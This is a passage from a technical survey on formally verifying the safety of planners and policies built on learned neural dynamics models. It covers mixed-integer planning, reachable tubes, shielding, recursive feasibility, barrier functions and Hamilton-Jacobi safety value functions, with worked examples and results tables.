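| Actions | given by a policy or a fixed plan | free, within the actuators' limits |
| Unsafe set | the agent must enter it at some step | the agent must avoid it at every step |
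| Objective | none, any solution will do | lowest cost |
| If there is no solution | the model is safe | the model allows no safe plan |

Avoiding an obstacle takes more constraints than hitting one. A point is inside a rectangle if it satisfies all four inequalities and outside if it violates any of them, so the planner needs extra binary variables for each obstacle at each step.

Neither column covers the problem of finding a plan that is safe from every state in a region. For that, the solver must search for a sequence of actions and, for each candidate, search for a starting state from which it leads to harm. A planner that solves the problem in the right-hand column has a guarantee only for the one state it started from, and a small error in the estimate of that state is enough to void the guarantee.

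### Planning by integer programming

HD-MILP-Plan was an early planner to apply the encoding to learned dynamics. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (Wu, Say and Sanner, 2019) describes tests with ReLU networks trained to predict water levels in a chain of reservoirs, temperatures in a building, and the position of an agent in a maze with a slippery centre. The planner linked copies of each network across the planning horizon and passed the whole problem to a commercial solver, which had a one-hour limit. The networks had one or two hidden layers, and most plans covered 8 to 20 steps.

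The method worked well on the smaller problems. Its plans for the reservoirs earned about 15 per cent more reward on average than a hand-written rule. In the maze, its plans went around the slippery centre, while the hand-written rule headed straight for the goal and failed to reach it in time. Computing tighter bounds at the start was worth the extra time for the maze, whose model had two hidden layers, but not for the models with one. On a harder version of the maze with 20 steps, the solver sometimes found no valid plan within the hour, and the agent stood still. A gradient-based planner still worked on this version, but it did not guarantee optimal plans.

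Wu and colleagues also found an early example of model error making optimal plans unsafe. In the four-reservoir problems, the optimal plans pushed the water past a safety threshold because the learned model was slightly wrong. The gradient-based planner optimised less thoroughly, but its plans did better under the true dynamics. The threshold was only a penalty in the reward, but a hard constraint on the predicted water level would also have depended on the model's accuracy.

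HD-MILP-Plan requires continuous state variables. For discrete variables, *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (2018) uses binarized networks, whose units output only +1 or −1. Dreamer's latent codes are also discrete, but the networks that produce them are not binarized, so this encoding does not apply to those networks.

Wei and Liu made safety a hard constraint and kept the problem small by planning only one step at a time. Their system is a simulated vehicle with four state variables and two controls. At every step, the solver looks for the controls that bring the vehicle closest to a reference path without breaking the safety constraint. The table compares this method with random search and a local solver when the task was only to follow the path. Random search draws 100,000 candidate controls and keeps the best. The local solver is Ipopt,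 a general-purpose optimiser.

| Dynamics network | Exact solver: error, time | Random search: error, time | Local solver: error, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ReLUs, 2 hidden layers | below 10⁻⁸, 0.36 s | 0.012, 2.1 s | 1.87, 0.03 s |
| 200 ReLUs, 2 hidden layers | below 10⁻⁸, 0.84 s | 0.012, 10.1 s | 1.85, 0.04 s |
| 150 ReLUs, 3 hidden layers | below 10⁻⁸, 1.24 s | 0.012, 2.8 s | 1.87, 0.03 s |

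The exact solver was faster and more accurate than random search at this sample size. It took longer on 150 ReLUs in three layers than on 200 in two, so depth seems to affect solving time at least as much as the total number of ReLUs. This suggests that long horizons will be slow to solve, since unrolling a model makes it deeper.

Planning only one step ahead can also make the vehicle brake too late. When only the distance to the obstacle was constrained, the vehicle violated the constraint in all 100 collision-avoidance tasks, because by the time the constraint took effect, no available control could satisfy it. Wei and Liu replaced the distance with a learned function that also accounts for speed and is related to the barrier functions covered in later sections. Violations then fell to zero, both in these tasks and in 100 tasks of following another vehicle at a safe distance. These tests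 used the learned network to simulate the vehicle's motion, so they show safety only in the model. Wei and Liu warn that the same controls may be unsafe on the real vehicle.

### BaB-ND: branch and bound over actions

BaB-ND applies branch and bound to the plan instead of the neurons. A plan with k control values per step and H steps is a point in a box with k × H dimensions, and the planner cuts this box into pieces. One round of the search goes as follows:

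1. Pick the most promising pieces and cut each one in half along one dimension, preferably one where the best plans so far lie mostly on one side.
2. Compute a lower bound on the cost of any plan in each half, using a version of CROWN.
3. Search each half with the cross-entropy method and record the best plan.
4. Discard every piece whose lower bound is above the best cost found anywhere.

Shen and colleagues tested the planner on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block past obstacles and threading a rope into a slot. After 20 rounds, it had discarded an average of 87 per cent of the space of plans.

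BaB-ND uses verification methods but doesn't prove anything. Over 20 steps, CROWN's bounds become so loose that BaB-ND can discard hardly any of the search space, and the time needed to compute them grows with the square of the number of layers. BaB-ND therefore stops the calculation partway back through the network and uses the range of values observed in its samples instead. An unsampled plan may produce values outside that range, so BaB-ND can mistakenly discard the best plan. That risk is reasonable for a planner, but a verifier that took the same shortcut could declare an unsafe system safe.

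The paper also tested exact mixed-integer planning on the same pushing problem, with the obstacles removed to make it easier. Out of 36 combinations of model size and horizon, the exact solver found the optimal plan in 6 and a worse one in 3. In the other 27, it found no plan within 300 seconds. The largest model it solved to optimality had 2,440 parameters for one step, 712 for three steps, and 232 for five steps. BaB-ND handled models with 530,000 parameters over 20 steps.

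In the six cases where the exact solver succeeded, the cross-entropy method found plans of practically the same cost, so what the solver added was a proof that no better plan existed. On the largest problem with obstacles, BaB-ND's plans had an average cost of 34.7, against 38.9 for the cross-entropy method. Without obstacles, the costs were 25.7 and 26.0. Systematic search seems worthwhile mainly when obstacles divide the good plans into separate regions, which is also when safety constraints matter most.

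### Set propagation and constraint solving compared

| | Set propagation | Constraint solving |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | sound but usually incomplete | sound and complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding |
| Counterexamples | none, and an overlap may be a false alarm | a specific starting state and trajectory |
| Longer horizon | moderate growth in time, but looser bounds | no loss of precision, but time can grow exponentially |
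| More dimensions | one pass stays cheap, but splitting the starting box grows exponentially | cost depends more on unstable ReLUs than on state variables |
| Activation functions | any function with computable bounds | exact only for ReLU and other piecewise linear functions |
| Graphics processors | well suited | little benefit for standard solvers |
| Online use | practical inside an MPC loop | practical for one step and a few hundred ReLUs |

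The row on activation functions may be the most restrictive for world models. Attention layers contain exponentials and products, which no finite set of linear constraints can reproduce exactly. A verifier can enclose them in bands, as OvertPoly does with the equations of motion, but the solver's answers are then exact only for the approximation. A solution may use a point inside the band that the real function never reaches, so the verifier has to run the model from the proposed starting state to check whether the accident happens.

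As the horizon grows, set propagation becomes less precise and constraint solving takes longer. Branch and bound on propagated bounds lets the user trade time for precision, since more splitting tightens the bounds. But Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) point out in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* that each further step deepens the unrolled network, which loosens the bounds if the number of splits is fixed. Larger networks cause a similar problem. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, adding neurons made a model's plans easier for the robot to follow but inflated the reachable sets.

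Akinwande and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by testing CLIPPER against OvertPoly, which relies on a mixed-integer solver. Much of CLIPPER's lead probably comes from running on a graphics processor, but users would have that advantage in practice too.

Speed matters most for online use. Shen and Chou run set propagation inside an MPC loop on systems with up to 72 dimensions. They keep it fast by storing every set in fixed-size arrays, whose size scales with the square of the system's dimension. Wei and Liu's solver took about 12 times as long to choose one action with a 200-ReLU model as Nath and colleagues' cross-entropy planner took per step with a latent model.

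## Proving safety when the agent chooses actions by planning

A verifier can bound a policy network and the dynamics network as one function, but a planner finds its action by running a search. A safety proof has to cover every action the search might return.

### Why a search is harder to verify than a network

An MPC planner picks

π(z) = the first action of the sequence u that minimises J(z, u),

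where J(z, u) is the predicted cost of carrying out u from the latent state z. To verify the agent over a box of states, the verifier needs the range of π over that box. For LeWorldModel's cross-entropy planner, it would have to bound the costs of 300 sampled sequences over the box and determine which 30 could rank best. If the cost bounds overlap, many different sets of 30 could win, and each would give the next round a different distribution to sample from. After a few rounds, the verifier may be able to conclude only that the planner could take any permitted action, and few systems are safe under every permitted action.

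The action can also jump when the state changes slightly. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar, and its planner steers −1 (left) when the robot is left of the centre line and +1 (right) when it is right of the line. For a box of positions that straddles the line, the smallest interval containing both actions is −1 to 1. That interval includes 0, which takes the robot straight into the pillar, although the planner never chooses it. Splitting the box along the line would solve the problem, but the verifier would first have to find the line.

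Random sampling also makes verification harder. Fixing the random seed makes the search deterministic, but the proof then holds only for that seed. Many planners also carry information from one search to the next. The sampling planners that Younger (2026) tested in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* start each search from the previous plan, shifted by one step, so the next action depends on that plan as well as the current state. Because the agent replans at every step, a proof over ten steps would have to cover ten consecutive searches.

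Researchers therefore tend to avoid verifying the search itself. Instead, they check the plan it returns, replace the planner with a policy that a verifier can handle, or monitor the agent with sampled rollouts.

### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Once the search ends, the plan is a fixed list of actions, and a verifier can compute its reachable tube whatever search produced it.

Many latent planners do much less to prove safety. The method in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) rejects action sequences whose estimated total cost exceeds a threshold, so it limits an estimate rather than a set of possible outcomes. The planner in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) has no separate check for obstacles. It relies on the model not predicting motion into them and on replanning to correct the model's errors.

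DiffReach, the tool in which Shen and Chou combine linear Taylor models with CROWN, computes tubes fast enough to use them during the search. The planner samples action sequences as usual, but it also computes a tube for each one and scores the sequence by

predicted cost + C × max(0, −G(tube)),

where G is negative if the tube breaks a safety constraint, and C sets the weight of the penalty. G can also penalise large tubes. After the last round, gradient steps adjust the best plan to shrink its tube.

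Because safety is only a penalty in the score, the planner can still choose a plan with an unsafe tube. Suppose plan A has a cost of 10 and G = −0.2, while plan B has a cost of 14 and a safe tube. With C = 10, plan A scores 12, so the planner chooses it. It chooses plan B only if C is above 20. A user who wants a guarantee has to check the chosen plan's tube separately and have another action ready in case the check fails. Nath and colleagues instead make the tube's safety a hard constraint and add a margin for the model's errors.

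DiffReach gains much of its speed by propagating one step at a time. Over ten steps on a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units, it was about 100 times faster than CROWN applied to all the steps jointly, and its tubes were only slightly looser. Splitting each starting box into eight pieces cut the tube's volume by 70 per cent and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, the planner ran about ten times a second, or five times a second when it included the gradient steps.

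In simulation, Shen and Chou compared this planner with ordinary MPC. Both did about equally well under small disturbances, but the planner with tubes succeeded more often under large ones, especially on a quadrotor. In one failure, ordinary MPC placed the pusher so close to the block that an accidental touch ruined the task. These are experimental success rates, and the formal guarantee covers only the learned model.

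### How the tubes behave in larger systems

The planning experiments used small models. The block-pushing state has five numbers, and the quadrotor's planning model tracks only its three position coordinates. For larger systems, Shen and Chou computed tubes without running the planner.

The largest test was a swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables and 18 controls. Spring-like forces pulled the quadrotors towards the swarm's centre. The starting positions and velocities were uncertain by 0.05, and the tube covered 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. The tube was on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the range covered by 100,000 simulated trajectories. Sampling can miss extreme cases, so the true excess may be smaller. The calculation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor.

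A factor of 1.37 per coordinate is a modest excess for a collision check on one quadrotor, where the box has three coordinates and its volume is about 2.6 times too large. Over all 18 position coordinates, the same factor would make the volume nearly 300 times too large. The swarm also appears to follow standard equations of flight rather than a learned network, so the test is better evidence of how the method handles many variables than of how it handles many layers.

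A robot arm with ten joints was harder, although it had only 40 state variables. The joint velocities were uncertain by 0.1 radians per second, and the tube covered 100 steps, or one second. The computed range of the arm's tip was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 1.96 times as wide in the other. With 512 pieces, the ratios fell to 1.53 and 1.44, while the running time rose from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. The arm was probably harder because an error in one joint moves every joint beyond it.

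Long horizons were the most difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a quadrotor with a neural controller to five times its original length, the median ratio of the tube's volume to the sampled volume rose from 1.9 to 18.6. This median excludes the 42 per cent of runs in which the tube grew to infinite volume. Splitting the starting ranges of roll, pitch and yaw into eight pieces cut the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite tubes to 24 per cent. The learned planning model had a ratio of 1.9 at the longest horizon, but it has only three state variables.

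### Training a model whose tubes stay small

The width of a tube depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce it. DiffReach is differentiable, which allows Shen and Chou to train the dynamics model on

prediction error + λ × the average of log(1 + V),

where V adds up the tube's widths over every coordinate and step, and λ sets the balance. The logarithm keeps a few enormous tubes from dominating. Training begins with one-step predictions and a large starting box, then gradually lengthens the horizon and shrinks the box. The same method works for controllers.

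On 1,000 random starting boxes, models trained this way had much smaller tubes than ordinary models and were only slightly less accurate. In principle, a model could also get smaller tubes by underestimating how far real trajectories spread apart. The prediction error discourages this, and Shen and Chou found that simulated trajectories matched the tubes closely.

### Replacing the planner with a verifiable policy

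Training can also produce a policy that needs no search. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu and colleagues train a policy network so that a verifier can prove it safe for the first K steps from every state in a starting region. The dynamics model is a small ReLU network, and alpha-beta-CROWN computes the bounds used in the proof.

Because bounds loosen as the unrolled network gets deeper, the method uses a curriculum. It divides the starting region into cells and extends the horizon one step at a time:

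1. Bound the state after k steps from each cell.
2. Collect the cells whose bounds overlap the unsafe set.
3. Train the policy on those cells, with a penalty for the overlap added to the usual reinforcement-learning loss.
4. Move on to k + 1 when every cell passes or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

For an unsafe interval from a to b, the penalty is (upper bound − a) × (b − lower bound), or zero if either factor is negative. If states between 1 and 2 are unsafe and the bounds are 0.4 and 1.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. It falls to zero once training pushes the upper bound down to 1. Training for step 30 could undo the safety achieved at step 12, so the method also stores cells that came close to the unsafe set at earlier steps and keeps training on them.

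The bounds must be differentiable, and the memory required grows with the depth of the unrolled network. Wu and colleagues therefore unroll the horizon in segments, as OvertPoly does, so training only has to differentiate through the last segment. For a 20-step horizon on the lane-following task, this cut the time for 20 training rounds from 185.5 seconds to 24.8.

One policy often cannot cover the whole starting region. With a single policy, the proof covered 97.6 per cent of the region for a two-dimensional quadrotor with fixed obstacles, and 74.7 per cent for a three-dimensional one. The method therefore groups the cells that still fail according to which constraint they violate, trains a separate copy of the policy for each group, and repeats this until every cell has a verified policy. At the start of a run, the agent looks up which policy to use. In the pillar example, a continuous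 network that steers left from one side and right from the other must steer straight ahead from somewhere in between, but two networks can divide the positions between them.

The table compares the results with those of five safe reinforcement-learning algorithms that do not train on a verifier's bounds. "Verified steps" is the longest horizon for which the proof covers the entire starting region. The baseline figure for each measure is the best result among the five algorithms.

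| Task | State variables | ReLUs in dynamics model | Verified steps | Baseline steps | Reward | Baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles by car | 4 | 20 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 32 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

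Some of the gap comes from small parts of the starting region. In lane following, the verifier proved one baseline safe for 80 steps from 99.8 per cent of the region, but for only seven steps from all of it. A failed proof is also weak evidence that a policy is unsafe. On the 2D quadrotor with moving obstacles, the verifier could not prove four of the five baselines safe for 50 steps from any part of the region, although more than 99 per cent of their sampled runs were safe. The verified policies had no violations over 500 steps from 10 million sampled starting states.

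The quadrotor steps last 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover one second of flight in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three. The policies are also less flexible than a planner. Each one is trained for a particular goal among particular obstacles, so a new goal would require more training and a new proof, whereas a planner only needs a new cost function. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also puts reachable sets into the training loss, so that a lightweight verifier can check the policy at runtime.

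### Shielding the agent with sampled rollouts

A shield is a monitor that replaces an agent's unsafe actions. The original shields came from formal methods and required a known model of the dynamics that affect safety. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, use a learned world model, Dreamer 3, in its place. Their agent has a task policy, which learns to earn reward, and a backup policy, which learns only to avoid violations. At every step:

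1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model generates 512 rollouts that begin with this action and continue with the task policy.
3. A cost predictor classifies each rollout as safe or unsafe. Learned critics estimate the cost beyond its end, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps.
4. If at least 99 per cent of the rollouts are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes an action from the backup policy.

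This would be impractical for an agent that replans at every step. With rollouts of 15 steps, the shield simulates 7,680 steps for each real one. If each simulated step required a new cross-entropy search of 45,000 predictions, a single decision would take about 350 million predictions. The shield could instead roll out the current plan, but the agent will probably change that plan at the next step.

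The intended guarantee is that, with 99 per cent confidence, an action that passes the test has at least a 90 per cent chance of keeping the agent safe over the look-ahead. The gap between 99 and 90 per cent allows for an error ε of 0.09, and the proof assigns half of it to the model and half to sampling:

- **Model error.** Let α be the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the true and the predicted next state. Over n steps, the predicted probability of staying safe is wrong by at most n√(α/2).
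- **Sampling error.** With m rollouts, the share that is safe differs from the model's probability by ε/2 or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−mε²/2).

The model must therefore satisfy α ≤ ε²/(2n²), so α can be at most 0.0000045 for 30 steps. If both distributions were Gaussian with the same spread, the predicted mean could be off by no more than 0.3 per cent of a standard deviation. The bound on α has to hold at every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and note that it may require thorough exploration of the whole state space, although accuracy in the states relevant to safety might be enough. Dreamer's training reduces a related divergence on average over its data, which does not bound the worst case.

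At the published settings, the sampling condition requires 1,309 rollouts from the learned model, but the experiments used 512. Under this condition, 512 rollouts give about 75 per cent confidence instead of 99. If the rollouts came from the true dynamics, 328 would be enough. The proof also assumes that the latent state retains everything past observations reveal about the true state, and it does not account for errors in the cost predictor or the critics.

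Even if all the assumptions hold, a 90 per cent chance of safety over 30 steps is a weak guarantee. An agent that always took the maximum permitted risk would have only a 3 per cent chance of completing 33 such periods, about 1,000 steps, without a violation.

In practice, the shield worked better than this suggests. Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with a version of Dreamer 3 that adds a penalty for violations, using Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. On the easiest task, the shielded agent committed 9,354 violations in a million training frames, compared with 24,996 for the penalty version, and its final reward was about 10 per cent lower. On a harder task, it committed 29,720 violations, compared with 52,157, but its reward was a third lower. The task policy also needed its own penalty, because without one it kept steering towards the hazard while the backup policy kept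 braking.

When the test fails, the agent switches to the backup policy, but the shield has simulated only the task policy. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the backup policy has converged and will keep the agent safe. No policy can keep it safe if it is already moving too fast to stop.

### When a safe plan leads to a state with no safe plan

A planner that checks every plan can have the same problem. Suppose a car's speed, measured in metres per step, can change by at most 1 at each step, and its planner plans two steps ahead. The car is 9 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per step.

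1. At constant speed, the car will be 5 metres and then 1 metre from the wall. The plan is safe, so the car carries out the first step.
2. From 5 metres, braking to 3 and then 2 metres per step brings the car right up to the wall without hitting it. This plan is also safe, and again the car carries out the first step.
3. The car is now 2 metres away at 3 metres per step. The hardest braking moves it 2 metres and then 1 more, so every two-step plan hits the wall.

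A planner is recursively feasible if following a safe plan always leads to a state from which another safe plan exists. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes this from one-step feasibility, which only requires the next state to be allowed. The vehicle that Wei and Liu tested with only a distance constraint lacked recursive feasibility, and it violated the constraint in all 100 tasks.

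Younger measured how often a latent planner fails to find a safe plan. The planner replaces the world model with a linear approximation around a candidate plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats. Every step of the plan must satisfy a constraint based on the predicted distance to the nearest hazard, minus a safety margin. With no margin, 37 per cent of episodes on a simulated course with many obstacles ended in a violation. The rate fell to 13 per cent with a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres, but rose to 43 per cent with a margin of 50 centimetres. At 50 centimetres, the planner found no safe plan near its current one on 26 per cent of steps and had to act anyway.

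With margins of 10 centimetres or more, between 93 and 98 per cent of violations followed a plan that the model had predicted would break the constraint. But Younger's planner has no fallback for these cases. When a sampling planner finds no safe plan, it also cannot determine whether none exists or it drew too few samples.

The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal safe set, a set of safe states within which a known backup controller can keep the system forever. Suppose the current plan u₀, u₁, …, u(N−1) is safe and ends in this set. After the agent executes u₀, it can form a new plan from the remaining actions u₁, …, u(N−1) and one action from the backup controller. The new plan is safe and ends in the terminal set. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent always has a safe plan.

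For the car, the terminal set could consist of all states in which the car is stopped short of the wall. This prevents the crash, but a planner that looks only two steps ahead could never exceed 2 metres per step, because it must be able to stop within its horizon. A larger set allows faster driving. From speed v, the car needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop, so every state with at least that much room can belong to the set. The plan in step 1 ends 1 metre from the wall at speed 4, where the car needs 6 metres to stop, so the planner would reject it in time.

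The argument assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly. If the real state differs from the prediction, the remaining planned actions may no longer be safe. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* addresses a similar problem for a policy that reuses stored actions. It solves a stricter version of the planning task, in which states must stay at least a fixed distance from the boundary of the allowed set. For a world model, that distance would have to cover the prediction error.

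A backup policy can also define the set. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes filters that simulate the backup policy for H steps to determine whether a state is recoverable. An agent can apply this test to the state that its next action would produce, and take the action only if that state passes. The test checks the policy that the agent will rely on in an emergency, which the shield of Goodall and Belardinelli does not do. It also rejects some safe actions, because another policy might recover from states where the backup policy fails.

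Standing still is an obvious terminal set for a car, but for an aircraft, or for a latent vector whose coordinates have no physical meaning, the designer has to construct the set and prove that the backup controller keeps the system inside it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes a method that learns the terminal set from states visited in earlier successful runs. Each of those states has at least one known safe continuation, but the learned set also includes nearby states that no run has tested.

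## Guarantees without a fixed horizon: barrier functions and safety value functions

The longest proof for a trained policy in the last section covered 80 steps. A terminal safe set has no such limit, because a backup controller can keep the system inside it forever. A barrier function extends this idea from the end of a plan to the whole problem. It defines a set of safe states and a condition on a single step that, if proved, guarantees the agent can stay in that set forever.

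### From one step to all time

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, the agent has at least one permitted action that keeps the next state in the set.

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state, and the set C contains the states where B is zero or more. With dynamics f and a fixed number α that is at least 0 and less than 1, B must satisfy:

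- start: B(z) ≥ 0 for every starting state z
- unsafe: B(z) < 0 for every unsafe state z
- step: for every z in C, some permitted action a gives B(f(z, a)) ≥ αB(z)

The proof is by induction. At the start, B(z(0)) ≥ 0. If B(z(t)) ≥ 0, the step condition guarantees an action for which B(z(t+1)) ≥ αB(z(t)) ≥ 0. An agent that takes these actions never makes B negative. Since B is negative at every unsafe state, the agent never reaches one, regardless of the horizon T.

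Take the car from the last section, which needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop from a whole-number speed v. If it is d metres from the wall, let B = d − v(v − 1)/2, the room left over after an emergency stop. One step of full braking lowers the speed to v − 1 and the distance by v − 1, so the new value of B is

d − (v − 1) − (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 = d − v(v − 1)/2,

the same as before. The step condition therefore holds throughout C. The two-step planner went wrong at 9 metres and speed 4, where B is 3. Keeping that speed makes B equal to −1, so the barrier rules out the mistake by looking just one step ahead.

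α controls how fast the agent may use up its margin. At 12 metres and speed 4, B is 6, and keeping the same speed lowers it to 2. This is acceptable if α is 0.2, since B must then be at least 1.2, but not if α is 0.5, since B must then be at least 3.

### Checking a whole region

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) restates a standard result that every safe system has a barrier certificate. The difficulty is finding one and proving it valid. The proof for the car took only a line of algebra, but a proof for a neural network requires a verifier.

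The step condition involves only one copy of f, so the verifier doesn't have to unroll the dynamics. But it must check every state in C, including states the agent would never visit, which a reachable tube could leave out. In a latent space, C may also contain vectors that correspond to no image, and the dynamics network was not trained on these. Unless a fixed policy supplies the action, the verifier must also show that a suitable action exists at every state in C.

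Researchers often use a second neural network as the barrier. They first train it to satisfy the barrier conditions on sampled states and then verify it over the entire state space, as *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, identify verification as the main bottleneck, because the computation it requires grows with both the size of the network and the number of state variables. They replace the usual SMT solver with CROWN-style linear bounds, which they compute on small regions of the state space, subdividing a region when its bounds are too loose.

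Their method is for continuous-time systems, where the step condition becomes a condition on B's rate of change, so they have to bound the network's gradient as well as its output. Latent dynamics advance in discrete steps, so a verifier can bound B(f(z, a)) directly, as the output of one deeper network. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) also uses bound propagation to certify a neural barrier, and feeds the bounds back into training.

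### Barrier functions for noisy learned models

If the dynamics are random, a barrier function can bound the probability of an accident. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, studied systems of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + v(t), where f is a neural network that combines learned dynamics with a controller, and v is Gaussian noise. In their convention, B is high in unsafe states:

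- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere
- B(x) ≤ η for every starting state
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state
- from every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + β

The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least 1 − (η + βN). To see why, suppose each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe. B starts at η or less and rises by at most β per step on average, so its average after N steps is at most η + βN. Since B is at least 1 in every failed run and never negative in the others, the share of failed runs is at most that average.

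If β = 0, the guarantee holds for any horizon. For a system with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, β must be positive, and the guarantee weakens with every step. This is because Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it can push the system out of the safe set at any step, and given unlimited time it almost certainly will.

Mazouz and colleagues search for B among degree-4 polynomials that are sums of squares. Such polynomials are never negative, so an efficient solver can handle conditions that must hold for every x. They divide the safe set into regions and use CROWN to bound f on each. If the resulting probability is too low, they add a controller that corrects the system's motion in the regions where β is too large. The table gives results for six of their ten networks, with the finest partition they used for each.

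| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Regions | Proved probability of safety | Time (minutes) | Probability with added controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.995 | 0.4 | not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 6.3 | 0.951 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 2 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.331 | 225 | 0.997 |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.384 | 401 | 0.951 |
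| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 171 | 0.951 |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.088 | 26 | 0.951 |

Without the added controller, the published values of β match the probabilities only if N = 1, so these guarantees appear to cover a single step. Even for the first pendulum, where β is 0.005, the same barrier would guarantee nothing after 200 steps. Comparing the probabilities greatly understates the effect of the added controller, which lowers β to 0.000001 in all the controlled cases shown. With that β, the guaranteed probability falls by only 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 steps.

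A low proved probability of safety may reflect loose bounds more than real danger. With a partition of 480 regions, the proved probability for the pendulum fell from 0.995 with one hidden layer to 0.124 with five, although all the networks model the same pendulum. Finer partitions helped, but Mazouz and colleagues identify partitioning as the bottleneck in higher dimensions.

### Proofs for thousands of state variables

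Alavi and colleagues have certified much larger systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. They do this by restricting the method to monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In a traffic network, for example, extra cars on one road do not reduce the number on any road later. The set of unsafe states must also be upper-closed, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe.

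For these systems, Alavi and colleagues prove that safety is equivalent to the existence of a barrier B that is also monotone, so verification takes far less computation. If B is high in unsafe states, then for any box of states and range of disturbances, B at the next step is largest when every state variable and every disturbance is at its maximum. A single simulator query therefore bounds B for the whole box. Under mild assumptions about the partition, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. If the training and refinement procedure succeeds, it produces a formal proof of safety.

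A world model could serve as the simulator, but its latent dynamics are unlikely to be monotone. Monotonicity requires every partial derivative of the next state with respect to the current state and the input to be nonnegative, which ordinary training does not ensure. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the usual construction tracks separate upper and lower bounds for each variable, which can reintroduce the looseness of interval arithmetic.

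### The safety value function

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a method from control theory, computes the best possible barrier instead of guessing one and checking it. The user supplies a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in unsafe states and positive or zero elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

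V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

If V(s) < 0, the agent will reach an unsafe state whatever it does. The states where V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest control invariant set that avoids the unsafe states. V also satisfies the barrier's step condition. By the recursion, V(s) is at most the maximum of V(f(s, a)) over all actions a, so some action leads to a state whose value is at least V(s). When V(s) ≥ 0, that value is therefore also at least αV(s).

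For the car, with ℓ equal to the distance from the wall, V is d − v(v − 1)/2, the barrier used earlier. A computer can find V by starting with V = ℓ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the recursion. At 5 metres and speed 4, the value starts at 5, drops to 2, 0 and then −1 over three rounds, and stays there. Each round covers one more time step, so the crash appears only in the third. Once the value has stopped changing at every state, the result covers all time.

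In low dimensions, a computer can store V on a grid of states. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, did this for neural networks that had learned a robot's dynamics. They verified a given controller over a finite time. Because the controller fixed the actions, they did not maximise over them. They assumed the worst model error at every state, within limits estimated from validation data. For a ground robot, the limits were three standard deviations either way.

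The ground robot's state consisted of two position coordinates. Gupta and Hwang trained models on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples and tested three controllers with each. All nine combinations were unsafe under both the learned and the true dynamics. A backward calculation from the obstacles then identified the starting positions from which each controller was safe, with small errors in some cases. For a drone with three position coordinates, the calculation erred on the safe side, finding fewer safe starting positions than there were.

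These results are close to exact, but a grid solution still contains numerical error, and three standard deviations do not bound the worst case. Computation time also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Gupta and Hwang's software had handled problems with up to ten variables, far fewer than the hundreds in a typical latent state.

### Latent safety filters

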